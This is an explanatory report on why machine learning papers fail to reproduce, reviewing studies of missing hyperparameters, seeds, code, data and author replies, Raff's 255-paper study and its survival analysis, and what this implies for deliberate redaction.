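# Which missing details block the reproduction of machine learning papers, and what this implies for deliberate redaction

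## What does it mean to reproduce a machine learning paper?

Machine learning is the building of computer programs that improve at a task by adjusting to examples. A typical paper describes a method for doing this and reports a score, which measures how well the finished program (the trained model) did on examples kept out of its training. Reproduction is an attempt by people other than the authors to obtain the same result. It checks the paper's claim. It is also how methods spread, because anyone who wants to build on a paper usually has to get its method working first.

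Several later studies use the definition in Gundersen's *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020). A result is reproducible if independent investigators reach the same conclusions using what the original team shared, which can include code and data as well as text. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) instead uses "reproducible" for work that repeats an experiment with the same data and tools, and "replicable" for work with new data. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) describes two research traditions that use the two words in opposite senses. Because usage varies, it is safest to read "replication" and "reproduction" as synonyms and to check in each case what materials the reproducers had.

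### From photographs to a score

Suppose a team trains a program to identify a tree from a photograph of one leaf. Its paper reports that a new design gets 91.4% of the test photographs right, against 91.0% for an older design. To reproduce those numbers, someone outside the team has to know or guess many choices the team made.

The first choices concern the data. The team starts with 70,000 photographs of ten species, throws out the blurred ones and keeps 60,000. It uses 50,000 for training, 5,000 for comparing settings (the validation set) and 5,000 for the final score (the test set). If it shuffles all the photographs together before dividing them, pictures of the same tree end up in both the training set and the test set, and the program can score well by recognizing that tree's peculiarities. Keeping all the photographs of each tree in the same set makes the test harder. A reader can't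 tell from the sentence "we held out 5,000 photographs" which method the team used.

The team also shrinks each photograph to 32 by 32 pixels, centres the leaf and evens out the brightness. Preprocessing means everything done to raw data before training, including the selection and the split. For text, it also includes tokenizing, which means cutting sentences into the units that a model handles. Even the order of the steps can matter. Gundersen says that swapping two of the centring steps used for a classic collection of handwritten digits might change the result.

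Next comes the program itself. Its architecture is the number, type and arrangement of its layers of artificial neurons. The loss is the formula that turns wrong answers into a single number, which training then pushes down. Hyperparameters are settings that the team picks before training and that the program does not learn from the data. One is the learning rate, the size of each adjustment. For a sense of how many there are, *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) contains a real recipe for CIFAR-10, a public collection of small pictures in ten classes:

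- a 14-layer network and 500 passes through the 50,000 training images;
- batches of 512 images, with a learning rate that climbs to 0.40 over three passes and then decays along a cosine curve;
- momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005, two further settings of the training procedure;
- random crops and horizontal flips of the images.

That is a careful description, and someone rebuilding the classifier from those lines would still have to choose the size of the crops.

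An implementation detail is a choice that appears in the code but not in the paper's description of the method, and the authors themselves may be unaware of it. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley, 2022) describes a case involving Keras, a widely used software library. The Keras manual named one rule for setting a network's starting values, but the code applied a modified version, and results obtained with Keras did not reproduce in another library, PyTorch. Other gaps come from tacit knowledge, which practitioners use but do not write down. Someone on the leaf team may know from experience that this sort of network fails at high learning rates, but nobody thinks to put that in the paper.

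Results also depend on chance, because the network starts from random values and goes through the photographs in random order. The random seed, which is the number that starts the random number generator, determines both. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained one small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds and changed nothing else. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, though most runs fell within half a point of the average. Picard concludes that the seed alone can cause a half-point difference between two runs, which is more than the leaf team's advantage of 0.4 points.

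The team also needs a rule for when to stop training, such as after a fixed number of passes through the data or when accuracy on the validation set stops rising. Finally, the evaluation code turns the program's answers into the reported score. Suppose half of the test photographs show oaks, and the program gets 95% of the oaks right and 87.8% of each of the other nine species. The score is 91.4% if averaged over photographs, but 88.5% if averaged over species. A reader who knows only that the paper reports "accuracy" could do everything else correctly and still get a score that is off by about three points.

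The leaf example is incomplete. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley collected from the literature 41 design decisions that can lead an experiment to a false conclusion, including compiler settings and the model of processor.

### What the authors share

Authors can release more than the paper. Artifacts are the code, the data and the trained weights, which are the numerical values that a network holds once training is over. Gundersen distinguishes four levels of documentation by what a reproducer has to work from:

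| Level | What the authors shared | What the stranger must still do for the leaf paper |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Description | Paper only | Photograph new leaves and write all the code |
| R2 Code | Paper and code | Photograph new leaves |
| R3 Data | Paper and data | Write all the code |
| R4 Experiment | Paper, code and data | Get the code to run |

Older articles may use these labels in the opposite order. *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (2023) records an earlier scheme with three degrees, in which R1 meant the fullest documentation and R3 meant a description of the method alone.

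At R4 the stranger can rerun the authors' code, but at R1 and R3 the stranger has to rebuild the method. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, calls a successful rebuild without the authors' code independent reproducibility, and attempted it for 255 papers. Rerunning the code proves less than rebuilding the method. Gundersen writes that repeating a computation with the same program on the same hardware means only that someone else pushes a button, and *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) adds that the results can still be wrong if the code or data contain errors. If the leaf team's split put the same trees in both the training and test sets, a rerun will repeat that error and return the same 91.4%.

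The difference is even larger when studying omissions. Code needs some value for every setting in order to run, so someone who has the code may never notice what the text left out. They would find those gaps by rebuilding the work from its description.

It is also much harder, at least for AI agents, which are language models that plan, write and run code over many steps with little human help. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor et al., 2026) gave agents 39 tasks of getting released code to run and reading off the results, and the best agent solved all of them. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) tested four other agents on 100 recent papers. The strongest reproduced 41% of the papers with released code, data and weights, and 12% of those without code. These were different sets of papers, so some of the drop may be due to harder methods in the papers without code.

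### Why success rates do not line up

Suppose the stranger rebuilds both leaf classifiers and gets 90.9% for the new design and 90.7% for the old one. Is the paper reproduced?

In Gundersen's terms, the leaf paper is not "outcome reproducible", because that would require every photograph to get the same label as in the original experiment. It may well be "analysis reproducible", since the same comparison again favours the new design. If the stranger had scored the programs in some other way and still found the new one better, it would be "interpretation reproducible". Raff counted a paper as reproduced when at least 75% of its claims held up, and as a last resort accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones. The result of 90.9% easily meets that 10% limit. Salunkhe and colleagues choose one number per paper in advance and require the agent's result to fall within a stated tolerance of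 it. The leaf paper would fail this test if the tolerance were 0.3 points.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) scores reproduction by degree rather than as a yes or no. It breaks each of 20 papers into hundreds of small requirements (over two thousand in one case), weights them by importance and reports the share that an attempt satisfies. Attempts may not use the original authors' code, but they may use an addendum in which those authors clarify points the paper left unclear. The score therefore measures reproduction after the original authors have supplied some of the missing details.

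| Study | What the reproducers had | What counted as success | Limit on effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raff | Paper, without the authors' code | At least 75% of claims hold | None stated | 63.5% of 255 papers |
| Starace and colleagues | Paper and authors' clarifications | Weighted share of requirements | 48 hours | 41.4% for human experts (best of three attempts, three papers) |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | Whatever the authors released | One number within tolerance | Computing budget of at most 96 hours on an H100 chip | 15% to 41% for the best agent, depending on what was released |

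These percentages measure different things, so it would be a mistake to rank them. Even a single project can yield several rates. In 2026 the company Hugging Face ran a 19-day event in which volunteers used coding agents to check papers from the ICML conference. The organisers' instructions, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, required a verdict on each claim and did not count a reduced-scale "toy" run as a full reproduction. According to Abid's summary in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 51% of the 2,226 papers had at least one verified claim, and 266 papers (12%) reproduced in full.

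The reproduction rate also depends on the choice of denominator. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) selected 30 papers, tried to reproduce 22 and succeeded at least in part with 11. That is 50% of the papers they tried but 37% of those they selected. If only full successes count, the rate is 27% of the papers they tried.

Whether a reproduction succeeds depends as much on the effort allowed as on the definition used, because a deadline turns slow reproductions into failed ones. Desai and colleagues cite a study by Collberg and Proebsting, who tried to get the code of 601 computer systems papers to run, without checking any results. They succeeded with 32.3% of the papers when time was short and they could not ask the authors, 48.3% when they had ample time, and 54.0% when they could also consult the authors. Nadgir and colleagues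 saw the same effect on a smaller scale when they gave people three hours to rerun a paper's code. A fifth of the sessions without an AI agent ran out of time, while every session with one finished.

### Stopped, delayed or uncertain

An omission can do three different kinds of damage to a reproduction, and a single success rate mixes them together.

A missing detail can stop the attempt. If the leaf team never releases its photographs and the trees have since been felled, even a skilled team cannot reproduce the 91.4% result. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues selected 30 papers to reproduce but dropped eight before starting work, because they had no practical way to get the data or hardware those papers depended on.

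A missing setting can delay a reproduction. Suppose the leaf paper lacks three hyperparameters, each with five plausible values. Trying every combination takes 125 training runs. At 30 seconds a run, the time Picard's small network needed, the search takes about an hour. At a day per run it takes four months, and nobody will attempt it for a model that costs millions to train once. So whether a missing setting delays or stops a reproduction depends partly on who is trying and what they can spend.

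Raff (2020), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, builds on this idea by treating a failed attempt as one that has not succeeded yet. For 90 reproduced papers with usable dates, the median time to completion was 53.5 calendar days and the mean was 218.8, so a minority took very long, though the work was not continuous. The analysis uses the hazard ratio, a tool from medicine, to measure how many times higher the rate of finishing is, at any moment, for papers with a given feature. As a hypothetical example, a hazard ratio of 2 for clear pseudocode would mean that among papers still unfinished on a given day, those with clear pseudocode are finished at twice the rate of the others.

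The omission can also leave the outcome uncertain. The stranger has a working leaf classifier at 90.9%, half a point short of the target, and cannot tell whether the cause is a mistake or an unlucky seed. Salunkhe and colleagues had the same problem in 76 of their 400 pairings of an agent with a paper, where the agent ran the experiment faithfully but missed the target number. Without a human reproduction on the same machines, they could not separate the agent's errors from variation due to seeds and hardware.

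The gaps in the leaf paper are accidental, caused by limited space, habit or oversight. Authors who practise deliberate redaction leave details out to prevent misuse, and they count on the gap being hard enough to fill that it stops a stranger or at least causes a long delay. An omission that only leaves the outcome uncertain would do little for them, because a person bent on misuse needs a working model but doesn't need to match the exact published score.

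## How often are the needed details missing?

How often reproducers lack a detail depends on how often authors leave it out of the paper's text and how often their released code fills the gap. Researchers have large counts of what authors document and share, but much patchier evidence on whether the code is complete.

### What authors document

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the largest count. The team collected 56,800 papers published by five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 and had a language model read each one. For the 52,328 papers that report experiments, the model answered seven yes-or-no questions: whether the paper links to code, uses an open dataset, explains how the data was split, gives pseudocode, names the hardware, lists software with version numbers, and describes the experimental setup,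 which is where hyperparameters belong.

| Share of experimental papers with | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A link to code | 13% | 69% |
| An open dataset | 68% | 91% |
| Both | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| At least five of the seven items | 8% | 43% |
| All seven items | 0.1% | 1.7% |

Although sharing has become normal, 57% of the 2024 papers lacked three or more of the seven items. Not every paper needs all seven, but each missing item leaves readers with something to guess or search for. In 2024, 27% of papers used open data without sharing code, so anyone reproducing them had to rebuild the method from the text.

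Hyperparameter reporting improved far more slowly than code sharing. The share of papers that describe their experimental setup rose by about 1.2 percentage points a year both before and after 2019, or roughly 12 points over the decade, compared with 56 for code sharing. The model's answers were also least consistent on this item. When the researchers ran it five times on a test set of 400 papers, it gave the same answer every time for only 74% of them. A "yes" means that a paper describes its setup, but the paper may not list every setting. None of the seven questions is specifically about random seeds or evaluation code.

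During this period, four of the five conferences introduced checklists that ask authors to confirm what they have documented, and the fifth introduced an optional statement. Coakley and colleagues compared the yearly improvement in seven items at each conference before and after the change. Improvement was faster afterwards in 15 of the 35 cases, about what chance would produce. Hardware was the exception. At NeurIPS, the share of papers naming their hardware grew by 0.8 percentage points a year before the checklist and by 11.7 after it. Authors may have complied because naming a processor takes one sentence.

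The survey probably overstates how often usable code is available, because the model checked whether a paper mentions a link, not whether the link works, and a fragment of code counted the same as a complete, documented package. It probably also understates how often papers describe their methods fully, since the check excluded supplementary files, where authors often put long lists of settings.

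Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the reproducible share of papers rose from 28% to 64%. They calculated this rather than testing it, by applying success rates from the small study by Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues to the mix of papers in each year. Those rates were 33% for papers with open data alone and 86% for papers with both data and code. The 2024 estimate equals the share of papers with both code and data only by coincidence. The calculation assumes that these rates hold at every conference and in every year, so it is better evidence about sharing than about reproduction.

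Other researchers find less code. *Position* (2026), which searched the full text of papers for code links, found code for around 50% of papers at three of the same conferences in 2024, and cites another study that found only 20%. Coakley and colleagues left out theoretical papers, but those were only 6% of the total that year, so this explains little of the gap. Differences in how each team looked for links probably matter more. *Position* also notes that many authors release training code without the trained weights, so readers must pay for the training run themselves.

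### What the released code leaves out

The code a paper links to may not cover everything in the paper. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen experimental papers from that conference. Their system, AuditOwl, uses AI agents to trace a paper's results back to the code that should have produced them. It retrieved code for 87 of the papers, but it found the producing code for every result it traced in only 8%. Someone with the leaf team's code might likewise find the script that trains the classifier but not the one that averages its accuracy over species.

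AuditOwl reported 609 discrepancies in those 87 papers, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them high or medium severity. Most were missing code or mismatches between the paper's description and its code. Eleven machine learning researchers then checked 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% wrong and another 8.3% trivial, so most of what the agents reported is real. The check didn't measure how many discrepancies the agents missed, and some of the code they couldn't find may be in the files.

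Mismatches are a different problem from gaps, because the text looks complete. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, collected 92 real ones from 72 papers and sorted them into three types:

- a difference, where the code does something other than what the authors describe;
- a paper omission, where the code contains an important component that the text never mentions;
- a code omission, where a step in the text has no counterpart in the code.

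Differences made up 55% of the mismatches, and the two kinds of omission made up the other 45%. In one case the authors describe scaling and shifting a layer's values by two learned numbers, but their code first squeezes both numbers into the range from 0 to 1, which changes what the layer can do. Someone rebuilding the method from the text would have no reason to add that step. About half of the mismatches concerned the core algorithm (25%) or the loss (24%).

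Baumgärtner and Gurevych counted only mismatches that changed the scientific method itself. They excluded ordinary bugs, standard engineering tricks, and cases where the code's default hyperparameters differ from the paper's but a user can set the right ones. Fifty of the 92 mismatches came from 171 published reports by people who had tried to reproduce a paper, so at most 29% of those reports contained a mismatch that met these criteria. The other 42 came from complaints that users posted about code, some of it not written by the original authors.

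*ReproBridge* (2026) describes another audit by AI agents, which found 238 contradictions between paper and code, such as a learning rate of 0.0001 in the text and 0.001 in the code. It also found 44 cases where the code lacked something the paper required, and only 11 where the paper omitted a detail. However, automated audits probably undercount the details that exist only in code. These agents extracted requirements from the paper and then looked for them in the code, which is a poor way to find something the paper never mentions. In Baumgärtner and Gurevych's tests, even the best language models detected under half of the real mismatches, and models had particular trouble with omissions from the paper.

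### What stops people who use the code

Audits can find flaws that no user has run into. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead studied problems that users reported on GitHub, the site where most researchers in the field publish code. Users there report problems to the code's maintainers by posting public messages called "issues". The team gathered 7,553 issues about reproducing 1,149 papers from recent conferences and sorted them by how the failure showed up.

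| Category | What the user experiences |
|---|---|
| Immediate crash | The program fails at the start, for example because a software package is missing |
| Late crash | The program fails during training or evaluation |
| Silent wrong setup | The released setup differs from the one in the paper: wrong configuration, missing weights, data of unclear origin, a different evaluation |
| Silent wrong number | The program finishes, but the result disagrees with the published one |

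Silent wrong setup was the largest category, at 52% to 59% of issues in each of the five groups of papers. These issues are harder to notice than crashes, because each script may run without errors while the user trains something other than what the authors trained. The user finds out only by comparing the code with the paper or by asking.

These shares describe complaints, so they don't measure how many papers have a problem. Li and colleagues kept only papers with at least one relevant issue, and popular code attracts more issues because more people run it. Users may also report only the first problem they hit, or fix a small one without reporting it. When the team had an agent inspect three sets of code with no reported issues, it produced 18 findings, and a manual check fully supported 14 of them. Three sets is a very small sample, but the result is consistent with the suspicion that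 an empty issue page often means few people have used the code.

A side analysis comes closer to a breakdown by type of omission. It covered 89 papers from the ICLR 2026 conference, each with exactly one human-reported issue that differed from the agent's top finding. The researchers checked the 89 top findings by hand and found concrete evidence for all of them. In 27 cases the instructions did not match the code. Another 23 concerned software dependencies or the computing environment, and 23 concerned missing or poorly specified artifacts. In 13 the workflow for evaluating or reproducing the results was missing. Only three were conflicts between the experimental procedure in the paper and the one in the code. The proportions are rough because the sample is small and leaves out every case in which the agent's top finding matched the reported issue.

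### What happens when people run the experiments

AuditOwl's agents backed about half of their findings with checks that a computer can run, and the GitHub issues came from people who had hit problems while trying to use the code. Volunteers at Hugging Face's ICML 2026 event went further and set out to test papers' claims by experiment. Abid reports that 51% of papers had at least one verified claim. This figure is based on 6,816 logbooks, which the 1,221 participants produced with coding agents as public records of the commands, outputs and findings of each attempt. Participants chose their own papers and covered about 35% of the 6,352 that the conference accepted, a total given in the Chinese conference report *ICML 精选 Spotlight Poster 汇总* (陈, 2026).

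The other 49% of papers are not necessarily false or missing essential details. Abid attributes many of the inconclusive cases to missing artifacts or to tests at limited scale, without separating the two. Hugging Face offered only $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who asked, and participants had to pay for any larger run themselves. It told agents to attempt a rebuild when authors had released no code, and allowed them to substitute a similar open model when the original model was not the paper's own contribution. Such a substitution did not count as a reduced-scale test, so a verified claim may have been tested on a different model from the one in the paper.

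The verdicts came from an automated judge. A single language model judged every logbook, according to a commenter who had analysed the public records and posted in a discussion thread begun by ProCreations, the participant who placed second. The commenter also found 405 claims that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. One of these claims was a mathematical result. One agent tested it at the very end of the range it was supposed to cover and saw it fail. Another agent tested mainly points inside the range, where the result held, and discounted a failure near the end. The judge accepted both logbooks because each supported its own conclusion. Abid also reports conflicting results for 242 papers and notes that some claimed falsifications turned out to be wrong on review. The event caught real faults, including a loss function in the code that differed from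 the one in the theory. Its percentages are best read as a record of what volunteers could show on small budgets.

SAI, a second and better-funded group co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, examined all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at the same conference, the top 0.7% of submissions. According to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, only 104 of them had open code. SAI completed 105 reproductions. More than 40% of the paper's claims held up in 34 of these, and more than 80% held up in only eight. The obstacles included code that would not run, missing files, incomplete instructions, broken dependencies and reliance on public models that had since gone offline.

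SAI estimated that completely reproducing a paper would cost a median of about $8,900, and more than $100,000 for each of 17 papers. A $20 credit covers little of that, so it is unsurprising that so many volunteer runs were small. A low score in SAI's audit can therefore reflect high costs and fragile software as well as missing information, and the published breakdown doesn't show how much each contributed.

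Sharing all code and data helps, but it does not guarantee that a paper can be reproduced. An appendix to *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) counts 28 papers with full code and data in the 2022 Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, whose participants report on their attempts to reproduce published papers. Participants could only partly reproduce 10 of the 28, so something other than withheld files prevented full reproduction.

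### Frequency by type of omission

The rows below count different things, so a higher percentage in one row does not mean that omission is more common. None of these studies gives a separate rate for missing random seeds.

| What is missing | How often | Who counted, and in what |
|---|---|---|
| Any link to code | 31% | Coakley and colleagues: experimental papers, 2024 |
| Retrievable code | 13% | Iversen and colleagues: 100 papers, NeurIPS 2025 |
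| Open data | 9% | Coakley and colleagues: experimental papers, 2024 |
| Code for at least one traced result | About 92% (not found by the agents) | Iversen and colleagues: NeurIPS 2025 sample |
| A method step or component, from either text or code | 45% of mismatches | Baumgärtner and Gurevych: 92 mismatches |
| Software dependencies or environment | 26% of findings | Li and colleagues: 89 hand-checked findings |
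| Artifacts, or a clear specification of them | 26% of findings | Li and colleagues: the same 89 |
| Evaluation or reproduction workflow | 15% of findings | Li and colleagues: the same 89 |
| Experimental setup, including hyperparameters | Trend only: reporting up about 1.2 points a year | Coakley and colleagues: experimental papers, 2014 to 2024 |

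## What predicted success in 255 independent reproductions?

To learn which missing details matter, and not just how often they are missing, someone has to reimplement the methods of many papers from their text, note what each paper contained, and compare the successes with the failures. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?*, reviewed 101 papers on scientific rigour in machine learning and judged this kind of work highly understudied. Edward Raff's 2019 study is still the notable large attempt.

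The study draws on notes Raff kept on the papers he implemented for JSAT, his machine learning library. He kept them because on an earlier project he had struggled to find and re-understand old papers when fixing bugs. From those notes he selected 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 that each proposed at least one new method. He had made all the attempts himself, starting between 2012 and 2017. He excluded papers by friends, co-workers and advisers, and any paper whose released code he had looked at before succeeding. The rule about code keeps the attempts independent, but it may also inflate the success rate, since people are most tempted to look at the code when an attempt is going badly.

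Raff applied the 75% rule described earlier, but judged some individual claims leniently. If a paper reported a 700-fold speed-up and he measured 300-fold, he accepted the claim, because such figures depend heavily on how efficiently each program runs. If a paper ranked its method against rivals, he wanted about 90% of the rankings to match. By these rules he reproduced 162 papers (63.5%) and failed to reproduce the other 93.

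Raff then recorded 26 features of each paper, which took him about 20 minutes per paper. The features ranged from the number of authors to whether the paper "looks intimidating" at first glance. He took most of them from the main text only, so a paper that listed all its hyperparameters in an appendix would count as not specifying them.

### Which features went with success

Raff tested each feature separately for a link to success. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if the feature had nothing to do with success. Ten features had p-values at or below 0.05, which he counted as significant. With 26 tests, we would expect one or two to qualify by chance, so the weakest results, for equations and tables, deserve the most caution.

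| Feature | p-value | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | 9.7 × 10⁻²⁵ | Excellent 45 of 45; good 70 of 78; ok 33 of 57; low 14 of 75 |
| Theory or experiment | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | Empirical 66 of 80; balanced 65 of 91; theory 31 of 84 |
| Authors replied to questions | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | Reply 22 of 26; no reply 1 of 24 |
| Hyperparameters specified | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes 138 of 192; partly 3 of 8; no 21 of 55 |
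| Algorithm difficulty | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | Low 82 of 103; medium 50 of 88; high 30 of 64 |
| Compute needed | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ | Desktop 135 of 213; graphics card 24 of 29; server 3 of 3; cluster 0 of 10 |
| Pseudo-code | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | Code-like 14 of 17; none 58 of 79; ordinary 67 of 102; terse steps 23 of 57 |
| Main topic | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Deep learning 27 of 28; Bayesian methods 0 of 6; others in between or very few |
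| Equations per page | 0.004 | Fewer equations, more success |
| Tables per page | 0.010 | More tables, more success |
| Authors' code available | 0.213 (not significant) | Yes 92 of 136; no 70 of 119 |
| Appendix | 0.330 (not significant) | Yes 60 of 101; no 102 of 154 |
| Year of publication | 0.964 (not significant) | No trend |

Readability was the strongest predictor. Raff measured it by counting how many times he had to read a paper before he had its whole method in code and only bugs could still prevent reproduction. An "excellent" paper took one reading, a "good" one two or three, an "ok" one four or five, and a "low" one six or more. The score therefore partly measures completeness, because a reader who can't find a step goes back to look for it. The "low" papers were also between 3.2 and 5.7 pages shorter on average than the other groups, which fits Raff's suspicion that page limits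 lead authors to omit implementation details.

A failed attempt may also cause a low readability score. When an attempt goes badly, people naturally reread the paper, and enough rereading puts it in the "low" group. The score therefore describes past attempts well but may not reliably predict new ones.

The hyperparameter result doesn't have this problem, because the feature can be checked directly in a paper's text. Raff counted hyperparameters as specified if a paper gave either the final value of each setting for each dataset, or the method of choosing the settings and the range searched. Merely mentioning a search wasn't enough. He reproduced 72% of the papers that met this standard and 38% of those that specified no hyperparameters. Still, he failed to reproduce 54 papers with full settings and succeeded with 21 that gave none. Authors who list their settings may also be more careful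 in general, and testing one feature at a time can't separate the two effects.

Pseudo-code is an outline of an algorithm in a form between prose and a program. Papers without it did better than papers with the ordinary kind, and papers with what Raff calls step-code did worst. Step-code is a terse list of steps that looks like a full description but refers the reader to other parts of the paper for the details. About half of the step-code papers had "low" readability. A paper without pseudo-code has to explain its method in prose, and Raff concludes that clear prose works just as well.

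Similarly, Raff reproduced papers with theoretical content more often when they also included practical detail. He called a paper "theory" if it contained proofs or mathematical arguments for its design, and "balanced" if it also dealt with practical matters such as deployment, unambiguous settings or tests of individual design choices. He reproduced 71% of the balanced papers but only 37% of the purely theoretical ones.

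Raff checked whether papers with many equations were harder to reproduce because they described harder algorithms or because they were harder to read. Equation counts varied with readability (p = 0.001) but not detectably with difficulty (p = 0.239). Papers rated "excellent" for readability averaged 2.25 equations a page, against 3.6 to 3.9 in the other groups. Raff suspects that tables help because they give the reproducer exact numbers to aim for, which are hard to read off a graph.

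Raff tested whether authors who release code also write papers that can be reproduced from the text alone. He never used the code, so his result doesn't show whether code helps the people who have it. His success rates were 68% for papers with released code and 59% for those without, which are too close to settle the question. Either answer would have been plausible, because authors who share code may be more conscientious, or they may leave details out of the text that readers can look up in the code. In *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, a 2020 essay in The Gradient, Raff recalls that when he presented the work at NeurIPS, half of the people who commented were sure that code would predict success and the other half found it obvious that it wouldn't.

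Appendices did not detectably help either, although authors often use them to get around page limits. The year of publication also did not matter, so the results don't support the idea that papers have become harder to reproduce. But most of the sample dates from after 2000, which leaves few older papers for comparison.

### Ten papers that needed a cluster

Raff sorted the papers by whether he would need a desktop computer, a consumer graphics card, a large server, or a cluster of machines to reproduce them. He had access to all four. He reproduced 63% of the desktop papers, 83% of the graphics card papers, and none of the cluster papers.

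Ten papers is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain why all of them failed. If cluster papers had the same 63.5% success rate as the whole sample, all ten would fail about once in 24,000 tries. A true success rate of 25% is harder to rule out, since all ten would then fail about 6% of the time. The results therefore better support calling cluster papers "much harder" to reproduce than calling them "impossible" to reproduce.

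Raff suggests two reasons why the cluster papers were harder to reproduce. Papers may omit how the cluster was organised, including how its machines were connected and how jobs were scheduled, and the shared software for spreading work over a cluster may have been immature. He credits the high success rate with graphics cards to libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which had already standardized much of the work. If he is right, a good library makes up for part of what a paper leaves out, because the authors and the reproducer use the same ready-made components. He had no data to test either suggestion, and all ten cluster papers are from before 2018.

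### What a reply from the authors was worth

Raff emailed authors with questions about 50 papers. He counted a reply if any author answered any email, and recorded no reply only after writing to every author.

| | Reproduced | Not reproduced | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An author replied | 22 | 4 | 85% |
| No author replied | 1 | 23 | 4% |
| Not contacted | 139 | 66 | 68% |

The simplest explanation for the gap between 85% and 4% is that authors supplied what their papers lacked. This is plausible. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a reviewing process based on the observation that authors often know relevant details that their papers don't state. But Raff did not publish what the replies contained, and other factors could produce the same gap.

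Pineau and colleagues raise the possibility of a selection effect, since authors who knew their results would hold up may have been more willing to help. Raff points to his own motivation. A friendly reply may have kept him working on a paper he would otherwise have dropped, and silence may have discouraged him.

Authors had replied about 22 of the 23 contacted papers that Raff eventually reproduced, but only 4 of the 27 he failed to reproduce. If the replies did nothing, authors' willingness to answer email must have tracked the outcome almost perfectly, even though people with sound results also change jobs and ignore messages from strangers. It is more likely that the replies helped, and that selection and persistence made the gap look bigger. We can't tell how much bigger, because replies were not randomly assigned.

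Pineau and colleagues also point out that large replication projects in other disciplines saw no similar improvement when the original authors took part. They take this as a hint that machine learning's problem may lie more in its reporting than in its results. The 4% partly supports that reading, because Raff had got stuck on these papers, or at least had questions about them, and almost never got further without an answer.

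The 85% success rate applies only to the 26 papers, out of 255, whose authors replied to Raff. *Position* nevertheless reports that Raff replicated 63.5% of the papers and that the rate "increases to 85%" when the authors help. A 2021 blog post, *What is a claim in ML-oriented research*, likewise describes the overall number as increasing with the authors' help. The 50 papers whose authors Raff contacted had a lower success rate than the rest, at 46%, presumably because Raff wrote mainly about the difficult ones. If all 24 teams that didn't reply had done so, and 85% of their papers had then succeeded, the overall rate would have risen from 63.5% to about 71%.

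### How long the successes took

One of Raff's successful reproductions took four and a half years of on-and-off work, and would have counted as a failure if he had stopped after four. He had already suggested a survival analysis for this reason in the 2019 paper, where he also pointed to the attempts then under way to rebuild GPT-2, a language model whose developer had withheld details. A reviewer of the paper asked how long the reproductions had taken, in a review published by NeurIPS (2019). Raff credits that reviewer with prompting him to do the analysis, which he released the following year.

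Raff took start dates from his reference manager and end dates from the version history of JSAT. That gave him the 90 completion times mentioned earlier, and he dropped the other 72 successes. He had no times for the 93 failures. He assumed that he had spent at least as long on a failure as on an average success, so he entered each one as still unfinished after the mean time of 218.8 days. The statistical model then uses only the information that the paper needed more time than that. When he repeated the analysis with the median, 53.5 days, the results were broadly the same, although algorithm difficulty was no longer significant (p = 0.07, up from 0.03).

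The analysis uses the Cox model:

λ(t|x) = λ₀(t) · exp(xβ)

The left side of the equation is the hazard, the rate at which Raff finishes papers with features x at time t, among those still unfinished. The baseline hazard λ₀(t) is the rate for a reference paper, and it can vary over time in any way. The weights β measure how much each feature raises or lowers the rate. For a single yes-or-no feature, exp(β) is the hazard ratio. The model assumes that this ratio is constant over time, so a feature that doubles the rate on day 10 also doubles it on day 1,000.

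A hazard ratio becomes easier to picture as a share of papers. Let S₀(t) be the share of baseline papers still unfinished at time t. For papers with hazard ratio HR, the share is

S(t) = S₀(t)^HR

The exponent appears because the rate always applies to the papers that are still unfinished. Doubling the rate has the same effect as going through the period twice. If one pass leaves half the papers unfinished, two passes leave a quarter. We can now apply Raff's hazard ratios for readability to a date by which half of the baseline papers are finished.

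| Readability | Hazard ratio | Still unfinished | Finished by that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 4.46 | 0.5^4.46 = 0.05 | 95% |
| Good | 2.70 | 0.5^2.70 = 0.15 | 85% |
| Ok | 0.85 | 0.5^0.85 = 0.55 | 45% |
| Low | 0.27 | 0.5^0.27 = 0.83 | 17% |

Raff reads these ratios as multiples of time, so that an excellent paper takes 4.46 times less time to reproduce. This holds only if the baseline hazard is constant. A constant hazard would make the mean time about 1.4 times the median, but among his timed successes the mean is about four times the median. The shares in the table don't depend on a constant hazard.

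They are still affected by the problem with the readability score. Reading a paper six times takes longer than reading it once, and an attempt that lasts a year leaves time for more readings. Some of the link between readability and time is therefore built into the measure.

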